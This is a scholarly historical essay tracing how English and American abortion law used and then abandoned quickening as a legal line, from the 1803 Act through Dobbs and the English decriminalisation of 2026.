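By the late nineteenth century quickening was still the legal test, but the Home Office had found a way to spare women who did not meet it on the day of their trial. When matrons decided that a pregnant prisoner was not yet quick, the prison doctor sent regular reports and the government reprieved her once the child had quickened.

This made reform seem less pressing. Juries of matrons were also uncommon, though Crosby shows that they were still in use, contrary to what earlier historians believed. Courts called at least eleven between 1900 and 1931, in about one in eight cases where a woman was sentenced to death. In 1923 an official wrote that they were called too rarely for a change in the law to be urgent.

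In January 1931 the Old Bailey convicted Olive Wise, a destitute mother, of killing her baby son. Matrons heard medical evidence and found that she was seven months pregnant, and three days later the Home Office commuted her sentence. Edith Picton-Turbervill, a Labour member of parliament, then introduced a bill to stop judges from sentencing pregnant women to death. She told the Commons that no woman reprieved for pregnancy had been hanged in seventy years, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. She objected that a judge still had to tell such a woman that she would hang. In the Lords debate, Lord Sankey, the Lord Chancellor and a former judge, called the procedure a "solemn farce" (Hansard, 1931).

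Neither speech attacked the idea that life begins at quickening. Crosby attributes the reform more to anger at the cruelty of the sentence and to Picton-Turbervill's persistence and political connections than to the old medical objections. The doctors had condemned the distinction in 1843, but it lasted another 88 years.

The *Sentence of Death (Expectant Mothers) Act 1931* abolished both the plea of being quick with child and the jury of matrons. The ordinary trial jury now decided, from evidence given in court, whether a woman was pregnant. A woman found pregnant, at any stage, received penal servitude for life, and one found not pregnant could appeal.

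Pregnancy still had to be proved under the Act, which required jurors to find that a woman was not pregnant unless the evidence satisfied them that she was. If Webster had been tried under it, her surgeon would have had to answer the question he had called impossible in 1879. If he still could not, the judge would have had to sentence her to death.

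## English statutes remove the quickening line, 1803 to 1861

Parliament first made abortion a statutory crime in 1803, using quickening to separate a capital offence from a lesser one. In 1837 it abolished both the death penalty for abortion and the quickening distinction, though quickening remained part of the law on pregnant women sentenced to death until 1931. An Act of 1861 set terms for abortion that still apply, with large exceptions, in England and Wales.

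### Lord Ellenborough's Act

Lord Ellenborough's Act of 1803 dealt mostly with shooting, stabbing, poisoning and arson. According to its preamble, attempts to procure miscarriage had lately become frequent, and the law had no adequate means to prevent or punish them. The first section imposed death on anyone who gave a poison or other "noxious and destructive" substance to cause the miscarriage of a woman "then being quick with child". The second section applied to a woman "not being, or not being proved to be, quick with child", and allowed a court to fine, imprison, pillory or whip the offender, or transport him for up to fourteen years.

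The words "or not being proved to be" allowed a conviction even when the prosecution could not prove whether the woman had quickened. Suppose a man gave a woman poison in the twentieth week of her pregnancy and she left the country before his trial. Without her evidence, the prosecution could probably not prove that she had quickened, so the capital charge would fail. If the second section had covered only women who were not quick, the prosecution would have had to prove that instead, and he could have escaped conviction by pointing out that at twenty weeks she probably was. Under the actual wording, he was guilty of the lesser, non-capital felony whether or not she had quickened.

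The Act also avoided the two problems of proof that had troubled English judges since 1348: whether the child had been alive and whether the defendant's act had killed it. The offence was giving the substance with intent to cause a miscarriage, and prosecutors did not have to prove that one followed. They had already tried this approach. Munby (2002), in *R (Smeaton) v Secretary of State for Health*, a High Court judgment that reviews the history of abortion law, quotes an indictment based on a case of 1802. It charged the defendant with giving dangerous pills to a woman "big and pregnant with child" to make her miscarry.

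Because of an odd gap in the drafting, a man who used an instrument on a woman who was plainly quick committed neither statutory offence. The capital section mentioned only poisons and similar substances, and the second section, which also covered instruments, did not apply if the woman was quick. It was therefore in his interest to prove that she had quickened. He may still have been guilty of the older common-law offence, but it carried no death penalty.

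According to Munby, the second section made abortion before quickening a crime for the first time. Dellapenna would disagree, because he believes that early abortion was already criminal. The section's introduction does not settle the point, because it states only that such attempts "may sometimes happen" and that quickening may be impossible to prove. Keown (1988), in *The first statutory prohibition of abortion*, takes the more cautious view that the common law prohibited abortion from quickening at the latest. He also finds two reasons for the old line. Felt movement helped to prove the pregnancy and the killing, and people believed, following Aristotle, that human life began with animation.

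The same Act repealed a harsh 1623 law on unmarried mothers whose newborn babies had died. Their murder trials then followed the ordinary rules of evidence, and a jury that acquitted a woman could still find that she had concealed the birth, which carried up to two years in prison. Gavigan (1984), in *The Criminal Sanction as it Relates to Human Reproduction*, treats the two changes together because abortion and infanticide were closely related in practice. In both changes, Parliament provided a lesser punishment when prosecutors could not prove the capital crime.

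### *R v Phillips*, 1811

Judges soon had to decide what "quick with child" meant in the new Act. In *R v Phillips*, the prisoner faced the capital charge of giving a woman a drug to make her miscarry. According to John Campbell's printed report, the woman swore that she had not felt the child move before she took it. The medical witnesses disagreed about when a fetus becomes quick and has a distinct existence, but they agreed that in ordinary speech a woman is not quick with child until she has felt the child alive within her. The entry *Quick with Child, or Quickening* in Law Dictionary, an old legal dictionary, cites Campbell's reports for the usual time of quickening, the fifteenth or sixteenth week after conception. In the modern count that is the seventeenth or eighteenth week of pregnancy, slightly earlier than the averages in the Greek and Danish studies.

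Mr Justice Lawrence adopted the ordinary meaning, which depended on whether the woman had felt the fetus move. She had felt nothing, so he directed an acquittal. Because her testimony was decisive, he did not have to resolve the doctors' dispute about when the fetus acquired a distinct existence. His ruling was later cited in *Commonwealth v. Parker*.

This made the prisoner's life depend on the testimony of the woman he had drugged. She might be his lover, his victim, or both, and nobody could contradict her about a sensation in her own body. The rule at least favoured the accused, since a woman who wanted to protect him could say that she had felt nothing.

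Prosecutors then tried Phillips under the second section. Lawrence now told the jury that it did not matter whether the woman had been pregnant, provided that the prisoner believed the drug would cause an abortion and gave it for that purpose. In *R v Scudder* (1828), however, the judges accepted a defence to the same charge based on proof that the woman had not conceived. The disagreement was over whether the law punished a dangerous act done with a bad intention or protected something in the womb. On the second view, a man could hardly commit the offence if the woman was not pregnant.

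### From two offences to one

Lord Lansdowne's Act of 1828 kept the quickening distinction and applied the death penalty more widely. It made it a capital offence to use an instrument on a woman who was quick with child, which the 1803 Act had not done. For a woman who was not quick, "or not being proved to be", it kept transportation for up to fourteen years, imprisonment and whipping, but dropped fines and the pillory.

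In January 1837 a royal commission on the criminal law recommended that Parliament abolish the death penalty for abortion. The commissioners wrote that, having removed the death penalty in their draft, they had also left out the distinction based on quickening. They thought this would help by "removing a difficulty in evidence" and by sparing courts a question that must always involve considerable doubt. Parliament passed an Act that year creating one offence for the whole of pregnancy.

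| Act | Woman quick with child | Woman not quick, or not proved to be | Proof of pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1803 | Death, for poison or a similar substance | Up to 14 years' transportation, or lesser penalties | Judges disagreed |
| 1828 | Death, for any means | Up to 14 years' transportation, or lesser penalties | Not settled by the text |
| 1837 | Up to transportation for life | The same | Not required, as judges held in 1846 |
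| 1861 | Up to life | The same | Required only if the accused is the pregnant woman |

The 1837 reform made abortion a single offence with a single maximum penalty, transportation for life. The maximum had been death for an abortion after quickening and fourteen years' transportation for one before it, so the reform reduced the maximum for late abortions and raised it for early ones.

The commissioners' draft had applied only to a "pregnant" woman, probably because of *Scudder*. Parliament left the word out, and in *R v Goodhall* (1846) the judges held that prosecutors did not have to prove pregnancy. Parliament was making prosecutions easier, but it brought English law close to the rule Basil had used to discipline penitents fifteen centuries earlier, which made guilt depend on intention, whatever the state of the fetus.

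### The doctors' case against quickening

Medical writers attacked the idea that life began at quickening throughout this period. Thomas Percival, a Manchester physician, wrote in *Medical Ethics* (1803), published the same year as Ellenborough's Act, that to extinguish the first spark of life was a crime of the same nature as destroying an infant, a child or a man. Theodric Beck, an American professor whose *Elements of Medical Jurisprudence* (1823) also appeared in London, argued that a fetus must be either alive or dead before quickening. A dead fetus would decay, and this one does not, so he concluded that it must be alive.

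The argument works against Blackstone, who had dated the legal start of life to when an infant is able to stir. It is much weaker against delayed ensoulment. Aquinas would have accepted every step, since he too thought the early embryo was alive. But he denied that it had a *rational* soul, and the absence of decay is no evidence either way. Percival went further than Beck's proof allows when he put the destruction of the first spark of life in the same class as the killing of a man. He also needed the claim that every stage of a human life deserves the same protection, which is moral or religious rather than physiological.

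The doctors also objected that women feel quickening at different times. A medical writer quoted in English Reports added that women often don't feel it when the uterus rises gradually. He compared the feeling to terror and said that fainting or hysteria often followed, as blood rushed to the legs and left the brain. His physiology was as mistaken as that of Medicus, but his observation that some women feel nothing did not depend on it.

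Because women first feel movement at different stages of pregnancy, the Acts of 1803 and 1828 could punish the same act differently. If two men each poisoned a woman who was seventeen weeks pregnant, and only one of the women had felt movement, only the man who poisoned her could hang, even though the fetuses were the same age and equally active. Quickening was also hard to prove, since the evidence was often one woman's word, so the rule lacked the certainty that might have justified this difference to some legislators.

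In 1849 the English obstetrician W. Tyler Smith made the most hostile attack on quickening, in a passage that Munby reproduces. He called it "a relic of theo-physiology, absurd and groundless in itself", left over from a time when people believed the fetus received life and soul at that moment. He pointed out that the law now punished anyone who destroyed an embryo in the early months, yet still allowed a pregnant woman to be hanged if she had not quickened. His complaint was therefore about juries of matrons, whose errors were already well known, and not about the abortion law, which had stopped using the quickening line in 1837.

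### Listening for the heart

In 1818 François Mayor, a surgeon in Geneva, reported that he could hear a fetus's heart by laying his ear on the mother's belly. Three years later Jacques-Alexandre Le Jumeau de Kergaradec described the sound to doctors in Paris. He had been using René Laennec's recently invented stethoscope, hoping to hear the fetus splashing in its fluid. He realised that the heartbeat could show whether a fetus was alive.

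Doctors now had a sign of life that did not depend on what the woman felt or chose to say. But with an early stethoscope they could seldom hear the fetal heart before about the eighteenth or twentieth week, which is roughly when women feel movement. The discovery therefore gave doctors better evidence more than it gave them earlier evidence. A doctor who heard a heartbeat at twenty weeks could confirm that the fetus was alive, but he learned almost nothing if he couldn't hear one at twelve weeks.

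The stethoscope was of little use in an abortion trial. The jury had to decide whether a woman had been quick on the day she took the drug, perhaps months earlier, and by the trial she was usually no longer pregnant. It could help a court when the woman was still pregnant, as when a condemned woman pleaded pregnancy.

### Did medical opinion change the law?

In *Anti-abortion legislation 1803–1861 and medical influence thereon*, the legal scholar John Keown (1988) reads the Acts alongside the medical opinion of the time and argues that doctors helped to shape them. The order of events broadly fits his argument, since medical writers attacked the quickening distinction before Parliament abolished it. Percival and others were also already saying that life began before quickening when Parliament extended the criminal law to early abortion in 1803.

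The details of the statutes fit less well with the explanation that new medical knowledge drove the change. The preamble to the 1803 Act mentions how common the crime was and how weak the existing law was, but no new knowledge about the fetus. Parliament kept the quickening distinction in both the 1803 and 1828 Acts, and the second even widened the capital offence. By then Percival's book was twenty-five years old, Beck's was five, and doctors had known about the fetal heartbeat for a decade.

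The commissioners of 1837 gave legal reasons for dropping the distinction. Quickening was hard to prove, and they had no further use for the distinction once the death penalty had gone. They did not write that a fetus is alive before it quickens, though they may have believed it. The "considerable doubt" they mentioned could refer to the medical dispute as well as to whether a particular woman had felt movement. If it did refer to both, doctors influenced the law by disagreeing in court, as they had in *Phillips*, at least as much as by agreeing that the line was false.

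The timing of these changes also owes much to wider reform of the criminal law. Parliament was removing the death penalty from many crimes in the 1830s, and the Acts of 1828 and 1861 were both part of larger efforts to tidy up the law on violence. Even the second section of the 1803 Act seems to have been written to close loopholes.

Professional rivalry is another possible explanation. The quickening test depended on a woman's sensation, or on twelve women called from the courtroom, so it gave doctors no special authority, and the medical journals were scornful of matrons. Rivalry may explain why doctors wrote so angrily, but it does not show that they influenced Parliament. The 1837 Act gave doctors no express right to perform abortions. It also removed one of the questions on which a court might have wanted their evidence, and after *Goodhall* prosecutors did not need a doctor to prove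 that the woman had been pregnant.

The law on condemned women is the best test of Keown's claim. Doctors used the same argument against its quickening rule, which they condemned in 1843, but the rule survived for another 88 years. The medical argument was therefore not enough by itself to make Parliament act. It probably made quickening easier to give up, because few educated people still believed that anything happened to the fetus at that moment. The end of the death penalty for abortion and the difficulty of proving what a woman had felt better explain why the change came in 1837. When Storer campaigned for stricter American laws in *On Criminal Abortion in America* (1860), England had been without the distinction for more than twenty years.

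### The Act of 1861

The *Offences against the Person Act 1861* kept a single grade of offence and named the pregnant woman as a possible offender. The earlier Acts had mostly been worded for offences by someone else, such as giving a substance "to her" or causing her to take it. Section 58 made it a felony for a woman "being with child" to try to procure her own miscarriage, and for anyone else to try to procure a woman's miscarriage "whether she be or not with child". Section 59 made it an offence to supply drugs or instruments knowing that they were intended for this purpose.

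If a woman wrongly believed she was pregnant and took a drug from a friend to end the pregnancy, the friend could be guilty, but the woman was not guilty, at least of the offence in the first part of section 58. Prosecutors therefore still had to prove pregnancy when they charged the woman herself.

Nobody in 1861 could detect a pregnancy in its first days, so exactly when one began mattered little until modern contraception. In 2001 the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children (SPUC) brought the case that Munby decided. The morning-after pill can stop a fertilised egg from implanting in the womb, and SPUC argued that this was a "miscarriage" under the 1861 Act. On that argument, many women who used ordinary contraceptive pills or coils were also potentially committing a crime.

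Munby rejected it, holding that a miscarriage, in its present meaning, is the end of an established pregnancy, and that no pregnancy is established before implantation. He declined to rule on when life begins, remarking that in biology this is a process lasting an appreciable time, with no precise moment.

Munby's line is close to the point when anyone can first tell that an embryo exists. The hormone that pregnancy tests measure appears only once implantation has started, and a test can detect it about seven days after fertilisation at the earliest. James Drife, a medical witness, said he regarded pregnancy as beginning when the test is positive. Munby based his decision on the meaning of a word and did not say that detection creates a pregnancy. Still, the courts had again arrived at a threshold close to the limit of what people could observe, about sixteen weeks before the average date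 of quickening.

Parliament later brought back a distinction by stage of pregnancy. The *Infant Life (Preservation) Act 1929* made it a separate crime to destroy a child "capable of being born alive". The *Abortion Act 1967* allowed a doctor to end a pregnancy if two doctors agreed that it met certain conditions. Since a 1990 amendment, the most widely used ground has applied only up to 24 weeks. That limit falls about five weeks after the average woman first feels movement, and doctors apply it by dating the pregnancy.

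### Women leave the criminal law, 2025 to 2026

A woman who ended her own pregnancy outside the 1967 Act could still face life imprisonment under the 1861 Act. Campaigners counted six women who appeared in court in England on such charges between 2022 and 2025, according to The Citizen's *England and Wales pardon women convicted under old abortion law* (2026). Tonia Antoniazzi, a Labour MP, said police had investigated more than a hundred women between 2020 and 2025.

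Nicola Packer was one of those who stood trial. During a coronavirus lockdown in 2020, she took abortion pills at home when she was about 26 weeks pregnant, past the ten-week limit for home use. She told the court that she had not realised she was over the limit. A woman's knowledge of how far along she was could still be central to a trial, long after quickening had disappeared from the law. A jury acquitted Packer in 2025 (Fox, 2026, *Automatic pardons ‘will be huge relief’ for women convicted over abortions*).

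On 17 June 2025 the House of Commons voted by 379 to 137 for Antoniazzi's amendment to end the prosecution of women for their own abortions, The Independent reported in *MPs vote in favour of measures to decriminalise abortion for women*. An attempt in the House of Lords to strike out the amendment failed by 185 votes to 148 on 18 March 2026, according to *Decriminalisation of abortion* (2026), a briefing by SPUC, which had lost the 2002 case and also opposed this change. The Lords also voted by 180 to 58 to pardon women convicted in the past.

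The measure is now section 241 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which provides that "no offence is committed by a woman acting in relation to her own pregnancy". It took effect on 29 April 2026 and covers both the 1861 Act and the 1929 Act, so it applies at every stage up to birth. The pardons followed on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Automatically Pardons Women Prosecuted for Abortions, Erases Criminal Records* (2026). They extend to women who have died and require no application. Police and courts must also delete records of arrests and investigations that never led to a charge, where they reasonably can. Antoniazzi expects more than a hundred women to benefit, but the Ministry of Justice has not confirmed a number.

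The reform does not extend to Scotland, which is reviewing its own law. Northern Ireland had already decriminalised abortion for women in 2019. In England and Wales, the 24-week limit and the requirement for two doctors remain, and sections 58 and 59 still apply to everyone except the pregnant woman. A man who secretly gives his partner abortion pills commits the same offence at six weeks as at thirty, even if she is not pregnant.

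## American courts and legislatures abandon quickening, 1812 to 1868

American courts were still applying the quickening rule when Parliament dropped it from English abortion law in 1837. After independence the states had kept the common law, including the rule in Coke and Blackstone that abortion was an offence once the woman was quick with child. Judges in Massachusetts and New Jersey defended that rule in the 1840s and explained it more openly than English judges had. State legislatures then replaced it with statutes that varied in date and wording. Lawyers still disagree about how many states had done so by 1868, which became a constitutional question in 2022.

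### Massachusetts keeps the rule

In *Commonwealth v. Bangs* (1812), Massachusetts prosecutors accused the defendant of beating Lucy Holman and giving her a dangerous potion to cause an abortion. The defence objected that no abortion had followed and that the charge did not describe Holman as quick with child. The court threw out the case, apparently on both grounds, but it gave no reasons, so later lawyers could argue about what it had decided.

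In *Commonwealth v. Parker* (1845), the judges settled whether prosecutors had to prove quickening. Prosecutors alleged that Luceba Parker had forced a sharp metal instrument into the womb of a married woman, and the trial judge told the jury that they did not need proof that the woman was quick. Chief Justice Shaw held that they did, because abortion before quickening was no crime at common law if the woman consented, although he thought such acts "in a high degree, offensive to good morals".

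A woman's consent did not fully protect the person who performed an early abortion. If she died, Shaw wrote, it was murder, and her consent was no more a defence than a duellist's consent to a duel. If she had not consented, the abortion was an aggravated assault at any stage of pregnancy.

Shaw explained that the old common law had recognised the child's "separate and independent existence" only once the embryo was mature enough for people to call the woman quick with child. He declined to examine the "physical theory" behind that view and left open how advanced a pregnancy had to be. In the same year the legislature passed a statute punishing acts like Parker's.

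### "The first physical proof of life"

In 1849 the Supreme Court of New Jersey reached the same result in *State v. Cooper* and gave fuller reasons. The indictment accused Eliakim Cooper of assaulting a woman who was pregnant but not yet quick, to make her miscarry. The court let the charge stand because it alleged an assault, but held that the jury must acquit him if she had consented.

The chief justice wrote that it was "not material" whether life biologically began at conception, at quickening or at some point between. Legally, he held, it began at quickening, because the embryo then gave "the first physical proof of life, no matter when it first received it".

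Blackstone had written that life begins in law when an infant is able to stir, which readers could take as a belief about the fetus. The court in *Cooper* removed that ambiguity by using quickening as a legal line, which it chose because quickening was the earliest available proof of life.

Felt movement is good evidence that a fetus is alive but does not show when it came to life, and the reasoning in *Cooper* does not depend on movement showing this. A doctor who testified that the fetus had been alive for months before anyone felt it move would only have repeated what the court had already granted. The English doctors' attack on quickening therefore did not undermine the court's reasoning.

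The opinion equates quickening with the first physical proof of life, but it gives no way to decide which governs if other proof comes earlier. If a doctor heard the fetal heart in the eighteenth week and the woman first felt movement in the twentieth, an abortion in the nineteenth would come after the first proof of life but before quickening. This can rarely have mattered in 1849, because doctors seldom heard the heart much before women felt movement.

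The chief justice defended leaving a life that might already exist unprotected by appealing to the principle that a reasonable doubt in criminal law should favour the accused. He had found no precedent before the English Act of 1803 for punishing an abortion before quickening when the woman consented. If society needed to punish early abortion, he thought, the legislature should pass a law to do so. He added that the law did not delay a pregnant prisoner's execution unless she was quick. Property law counted a child from conception, but in his view its rules were not meant to keep the embryo alive.

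His history was less reliable. He was certain that Bracton required quickening for homicide, although Bracton's word meant "ensouled" and came from church lawyers. He was more reliable on the English indictment of 1802, which prosecutors in both states cited as their best precedent. It charged an assault, so it did not show that abortion with the woman's consent was a crime.

According to a note in the printed report, *Cooper* prompted New Jersey's legislature to pass an Act on 1 March 1849 that made the conduct an offence. The reasoning survived in *Evans v. People* (1872), where a New York court wrote that the law had fixed on quickening because fetal movements were the first clear evidence of life. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court quoted both *Cooper* and *Evans* when it discussed the origin of the quickening rule.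 The Court thought the origin was unclear, and that it mattered little because the states had abandoned the rule.

### Pennsylvania rejects it

One year after *Cooper*, the court in *Mills v. Commonwealth* (1850) refused to require quickening in Pennsylvania. The court said the rule "never ought to have been the law anywhere", more or less conceding that some jurisdictions had followed it.

Francis Wharton, who wrote a treatise on American criminal law, had already argued that abortion was a common-law crime at every stage, citing an earlier Pennsylvania case. The New Jersey judges found that the indictment in that case had described the woman as quick. *Mills* gave Wharton's view better support. In an 1857 edition of his treatise, he called the quickening distinction contrary to both medical experience and common-law principles.

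*Mills* was unusual, however. Aaron Tang, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, points out that *Dobbs* cites no earlier American decision that punished abortion before quickening at common law, and that the next one it cites dates from 1880 (Tang (2023), in *After Dobbs*). Courts mostly kept the quickening rule until legislatures abolished it.

### Storer's argument

Storer, a Boston doctor and member of the American Medical Association (AMA), thought the law was confused about whom abortion harmed. He reasoned that a person who causes an abortion hardly ever means to hurt the woman, who has usually asked for it, but always means to harm the fetus. Yet the law treated abortion mainly as an offence against the woman, and in Massachusetts it remained a misdemeanour at every stage of pregnancy unless she died. He added that if the law were meant to protect her, its penalties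 were backwards, because they were lightest in early pregnancy, when he believed she faced the greatest danger. Modern doctors would say the danger is greater later in pregnancy.

Storer's case depended on the nature of the fetus, which he argued was a separate being from the start. He reasoned that the ovum loses all connection with the mother while it passes through the Fallopian tube and cannot merge with her again when it attaches to the womb. But an unfertilised ovum also travels unattached, so by this reasoning it would be a separate being too. Storer needed another reason to choose conception, and he argued that the father could influence the child's character only at that moment.

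Storer also repeated Theodric Beck's argument that a fetus must be alive before quickening because it is plainly not dead. He put quickening at 115 to 130 days after conception, about 18 to 20 weeks of pregnancy in the modern count. But some women never felt it, and an attendant could sometimes detect movement when the mother could not. Fetuses born before quickening had been seen to move. Because the mother did not control these movements, Storer concluded that the fetus had a nervous centre of its own.

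All this supports the claim that a fetus is alive before quickening, but it does not establish Storer's conclusion that killing an embryo is murder from conception. Storer dismissed metaphysicians' views on the "potential man" as useless and bewildering, then asserted that any human life implies "an intellectual, moral, and spiritual nature". Aquinas had accepted that the early embryo was alive but denied that it had a rational soul. Like earlier theologians, Storer relied on a property that could not be observed, but he inferred it from life, whereas they had inferred it from human shape.

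Storer's evidence contradicted what his patients told him, but it did not refute *Cooper*, because the New Jersey court had allowed that life might begin at conception. Many of his patients sincerely believed, he reported, that until the womb gave some perceptible sign of life, its contents were "lifeless and inert matter" that they could expel without guilt. Montrose Pallen, another doctor who opposed abortion, told of a married woman whose pastor had assured her that abortion before four months was no crime because the child was not alive. Storer had a good argument against these women, who took quickening as evidence of when life began. But the New Jersey judges used quickening as a legal line, so against them he needed to argue that the law should protect a life as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can prove it is there.

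The AMA took up the cause in its *Report on Criminal Abortion* (1859), written by a committee that Storer chaired. The report blamed abortion partly on the popular belief that a fetus is not alive until quickening. *Dobbs* lists the report among the nineteenth-century writings that criticised the quickening distinction.

### Why did legislatures act?

Finnis and George argue in *Equal Protection and the Unborn Child* that most states had given up the quickening requirement by 1860 because embryology had shown that a distinct human being begins at conception. According to a review by Clarke Forsythe for the Federalist Society, Dellapenna holds that legislators wanted to protect women's health as well as the unborn.

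The clearest evidence that embryology influenced the change comes from Virginia. In 1849 two lawyers revising the state's code proposed ending the distinction between a quick child and one that was not quick. They called it "a vulgar and antiquated error" that medical science had disproved long ago, and relied on a letter from a doctor. The English commissioners of 1837 had given only legal reasons.

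In New Jersey, the evidence suggests that lawmakers wanted to protect the woman instead. In *State v. Murphy* (1858), the state's supreme court explained that the Act of 1849 was meant to cure the common law's failure to protect her. Its design "was not to prevent the procuring of abortions" so much as to guard her life and health. Tang notes that two of the judges had good reason to know the Act's purpose, since Henry Green had been its main proponent and Daniel Haines had signed it as governor. Louisiana and Nebraska seem to have had a similar concern, since their laws named drugs or poisons but not instruments. Savin, a poison from an evergreen shrub, had killed many women who took it to miscarry.

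Tang's later article *Lessons from Lawrence* (2024) cites work by the historian James Mohr and the law professor Reva Siegel on less creditable motives. On this account, an all-male medical profession wanted to drive out its competitors, and hostility to immigrants and contempt for women aided the campaign.

Storer's book gives some support to the argument about competition. He admitted that doctors hesitated to attack "a powerful and acknowledged moneyed interest", and that a doctor who seemed more scrupulous than his rivals might lose patients. A law that bound everyone would have removed that disadvantage. He also called medical men "the physical guardians of women and their offspring" and said their knowledge obliged them to guide public opinion and the courts.

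On women's duties, Storer appealed to a maternal instinct so strong that a mother would often die to save her child, and he cited shrinking families as evidence that abortion was common. This fits Siegel's account of how the campaigners saw women. It is weaker evidence that they feared immigrants, because a person can worry about small families without that fear. Siegel also argues in *How History and Tradition Perpetuates Inequality* that tying constitutional rights to laws of this period gives special weight to legislatures that women could not vote for. That argument holds whatever the legislators' motives were.

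These explanations are compatible. A doctor could sincerely believe that life begins at conception and also want his unlicensed competitors imprisoned. But most of the evidence about motives concerns the doctors who campaigned, and the legislators who voted with them may have had other reasons. New Jersey is the state where people who made the law later explained it, and they cited women's health. I am therefore wary of any single explanation for the whole country.

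As in England, the record of enforcement is hard to interpret. The historian Patricia Cline Cohen searched newspapers from 1820 to 1860 and found reports of 225 abortion cases, most of them at four to six months. Only four were clear convictions for an abortion before quickening that the woman survived, all in New York. Tang suggests that most states may never have enforced their early bans. That could mean officials did not care about early abortion, or that they could not prove a woman had been pregnant.

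### Twenty-eight states or sixteen?

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in July 1868, forbids states to take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and *Roe* found a right to abortion in that liberty. In *Dobbs*, Justice Alito concluded that such a right was not "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", chiefly because 28 of the 37 states had made abortion a crime even before quickening by 1868. Eight of the other nine had done so by 1910.

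Even scholars who agreed with Alito had slightly different totals. National Review reports that Finnis had earlier counted 27 states by the end of 1868, as had Dellapenna. Alito thought these counts missed Rhode Island. A brief for the American Historical Association, on the other side of the case, gave a total of 26, leaving out Nebraska and West Virginia.

Tang disputes twelve of the 28, which would leave as few as 16. In his 2024 article he calls that number tentative.

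| States | Tang's objection |
|---|---|
| Alabama, Oregon, Texas, Virginia, West Virginia | The statute used general words, but people at the time, or later officials, read it as covering only a quick child |
| Louisiana, Nebraska | The law banned drugs or poisons and left instruments alone |
| New Jersey | The law aimed at dangerous methods |
| Florida | The law came four weeks too late |
| California, Illinois, Nevada | The statute used general words, and circumstantial evidence suggests that the old limit survived |

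Some of these objections have little to do with quickening. Florida passed its ban on 6 August 1868, four weeks after the amendment became law on 9 July. The delay matters if the test is what the law was on the day of ratification, but it hardly suggests that Floridians were attached to the quickening line. Louisiana and Nebraska punished abortion by drugs at every stage, so they had given up quickening for the method their laws covered. Whether to count them depends on whether the question is which states had dropped the quickening line or which had banned every early abortion.

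The evidence on Oregon is late and comes from people with something to gain. In 1909 prosecutors there said that abortion was not a crime unless it killed the mother or "a quick fœtus". They were trying to save a conviction after bringing up a witness's abortion, and calling it lawful helped them argue that they had not unfairly discredited her.

Finnis and George answered Tang state by state and again counted 28 states, according to National Review. They called his work "historically even more error-strewn" than that of Cyril Means, the lawyer on whom *Roe* had relied. UFFL's *Finnis and George Response to Aaron Tang* repeats that judgment with approval.

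### Alabama: one slander case, two readings

An Alabama statute of 1841 punished anyone who gave medicines to "any pregnant woman", or used an instrument on her, to make her miscarry. The statute did not mention quickening, so Alito counted Alabama among the 28. The dispute over whether it belongs there is about *Smith v. Gaffard* (1857), a slander case.

Caroline Smith sued James Gaffard for saying in public that she had "taken something to make her lose" a child. Alabama law allowed the suit only if he had accused her of an indictable crime or an offence involving moral turpitude. The state's supreme court noted that the statute punished the person who gave the drug but not the woman who took it. At common law, the court wrote, producing a miscarriage was an offence if the mother was quick with child. Smith lost because Gaffard had not said that she was quick.

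Tang reads the court as saying that performing an abortion before quickening was not a crime, even under the statute. He notes that the court cited *Bangs*, *Parker* and *Cooper*, and that in all three the defendant was the person accused of causing the abortion. Eugene Quay, who opposed abortion, also thought *Smith* limited the statute this way. Tang reports that Finnis and George read the sentence differently. They say the court found that the statute did not apply to the woman, then turned to the common law to see whether she could have committed a crime herself.

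Tang calls the three citations decisive, but *Cooper* counts against him. Its conclusion covers abortion "by the mother, or by another with her assent", so a court could cite it for a rule about the woman's own act. The order of the Alabama court's reasoning also favours Finnis and George. Gaffard had accused Smith of taking something herself, and the court uses the word "quick" only after it turns from the statute to the common law. Tang replies that by 2007 a researcher had found no American court that upheld a woman's conviction for her own abortion. That makes it unlikely that Alabama would have convicted Smith, but the court could still have stated a rule that was never enforced.

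Tang has better evidence outside the judgment. In 1859 a doctor in Mobile wrote to Storer regretting that Alabama had not yet banned abortion before quickening. He may have misread the statute, but he had a professional reason to know it, and he would have preferred a ban. *Smith* probably did not limit the statute to abortions after quickening, but at least one informed Alabamian thought that earlier abortions were still legal.

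Alabama accounts for a difference of only one between the totals, but they differ by as much as twelve, partly because each side starts from a different presumption. Tang applies an old maxim that courts should read statutes narrowly when they change the common law. Under that maxim, a statute covering "any pregnant woman" keeps the quickening limit unless the legislature clearly removed it. Finnis and George take the general words as written. The same choice of presumption affects how each side counts Texas, Oregon, California, Illinois and Nevada, and in most of those states there is little other evidence to settle the question.

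Virginia is a harder case for Tang. Its 1848 law set a prison term of one to five years for destroying a quick child and less than twelve months for destroying one that was not quick. The 1849 code dropped the lower penalty and applied the one-to-five-year term to destroying an "unborn child". The revisers had said they wanted to abolish the distinction. Tang argues that the public would have understood the change as making early abortion lawful, and points out that the legislature never voted on the revisers' note. He also cites R. H. Tatum, a Virginia doctor who complained in 1856 that few states punished abortion before quickening and did not name Virginia among them. But Tatum named only New York, Missouri and "one or two other states", which could have included Virginia.

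Tang also notes that Virginia still executed pregnant women who were not quick. England did the same for almost a century after it removed quickening from its abortion law, so the abortion rule could change without the execution rule. The revisers who wrote the text explained its purpose, and their explanation seems the better guide.

### What would the right number prove?

National Review argues that even if Tang's count is correct and 16 states banned abortion throughout pregnancy, a right to abortion can hardly have been deeply rooted. The magazine adds that the law discouraged early abortion even where it did not punish it, for example by refusing to enforce contracts for it. Tang now uses his count mainly to answer Finnis and George, who hold that the Fourteenth Amendment protects the unborn as persons. He replies that if they were right, most states would, by his figures, have been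 violating the amendment they had just ratified.

The two sides also disagree about what "quick" meant. Finnis and George point out that Blackstone wrote "able to stir" and not "felt by the mother to stir", and they suggest that the common law may have protected a fetus from about six weeks. *Dobbs* leaves that question open. But the American judges who applied the rule in the 1840s had a later point in mind. Shaw cited *R v Phillips*, where the test was what the woman had felt, and *Cooper* dates the law's protection from physical proof, which nobody could have had at six weeks.

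*Dobbs* says that the states abandoned the quickening distinction as they criminalised abortion at all stages. Some states, however, kept it to grade the offence.

| Law | Woman quick with child | Woman not quick |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 1848 | One to five years in prison | Less than twelve months |
| Kansas, 1859 | Manslaughter in the second degree | Up to one year in a county jail |
| Florida, August 1868 | Manslaughter | One to seven years in prison |

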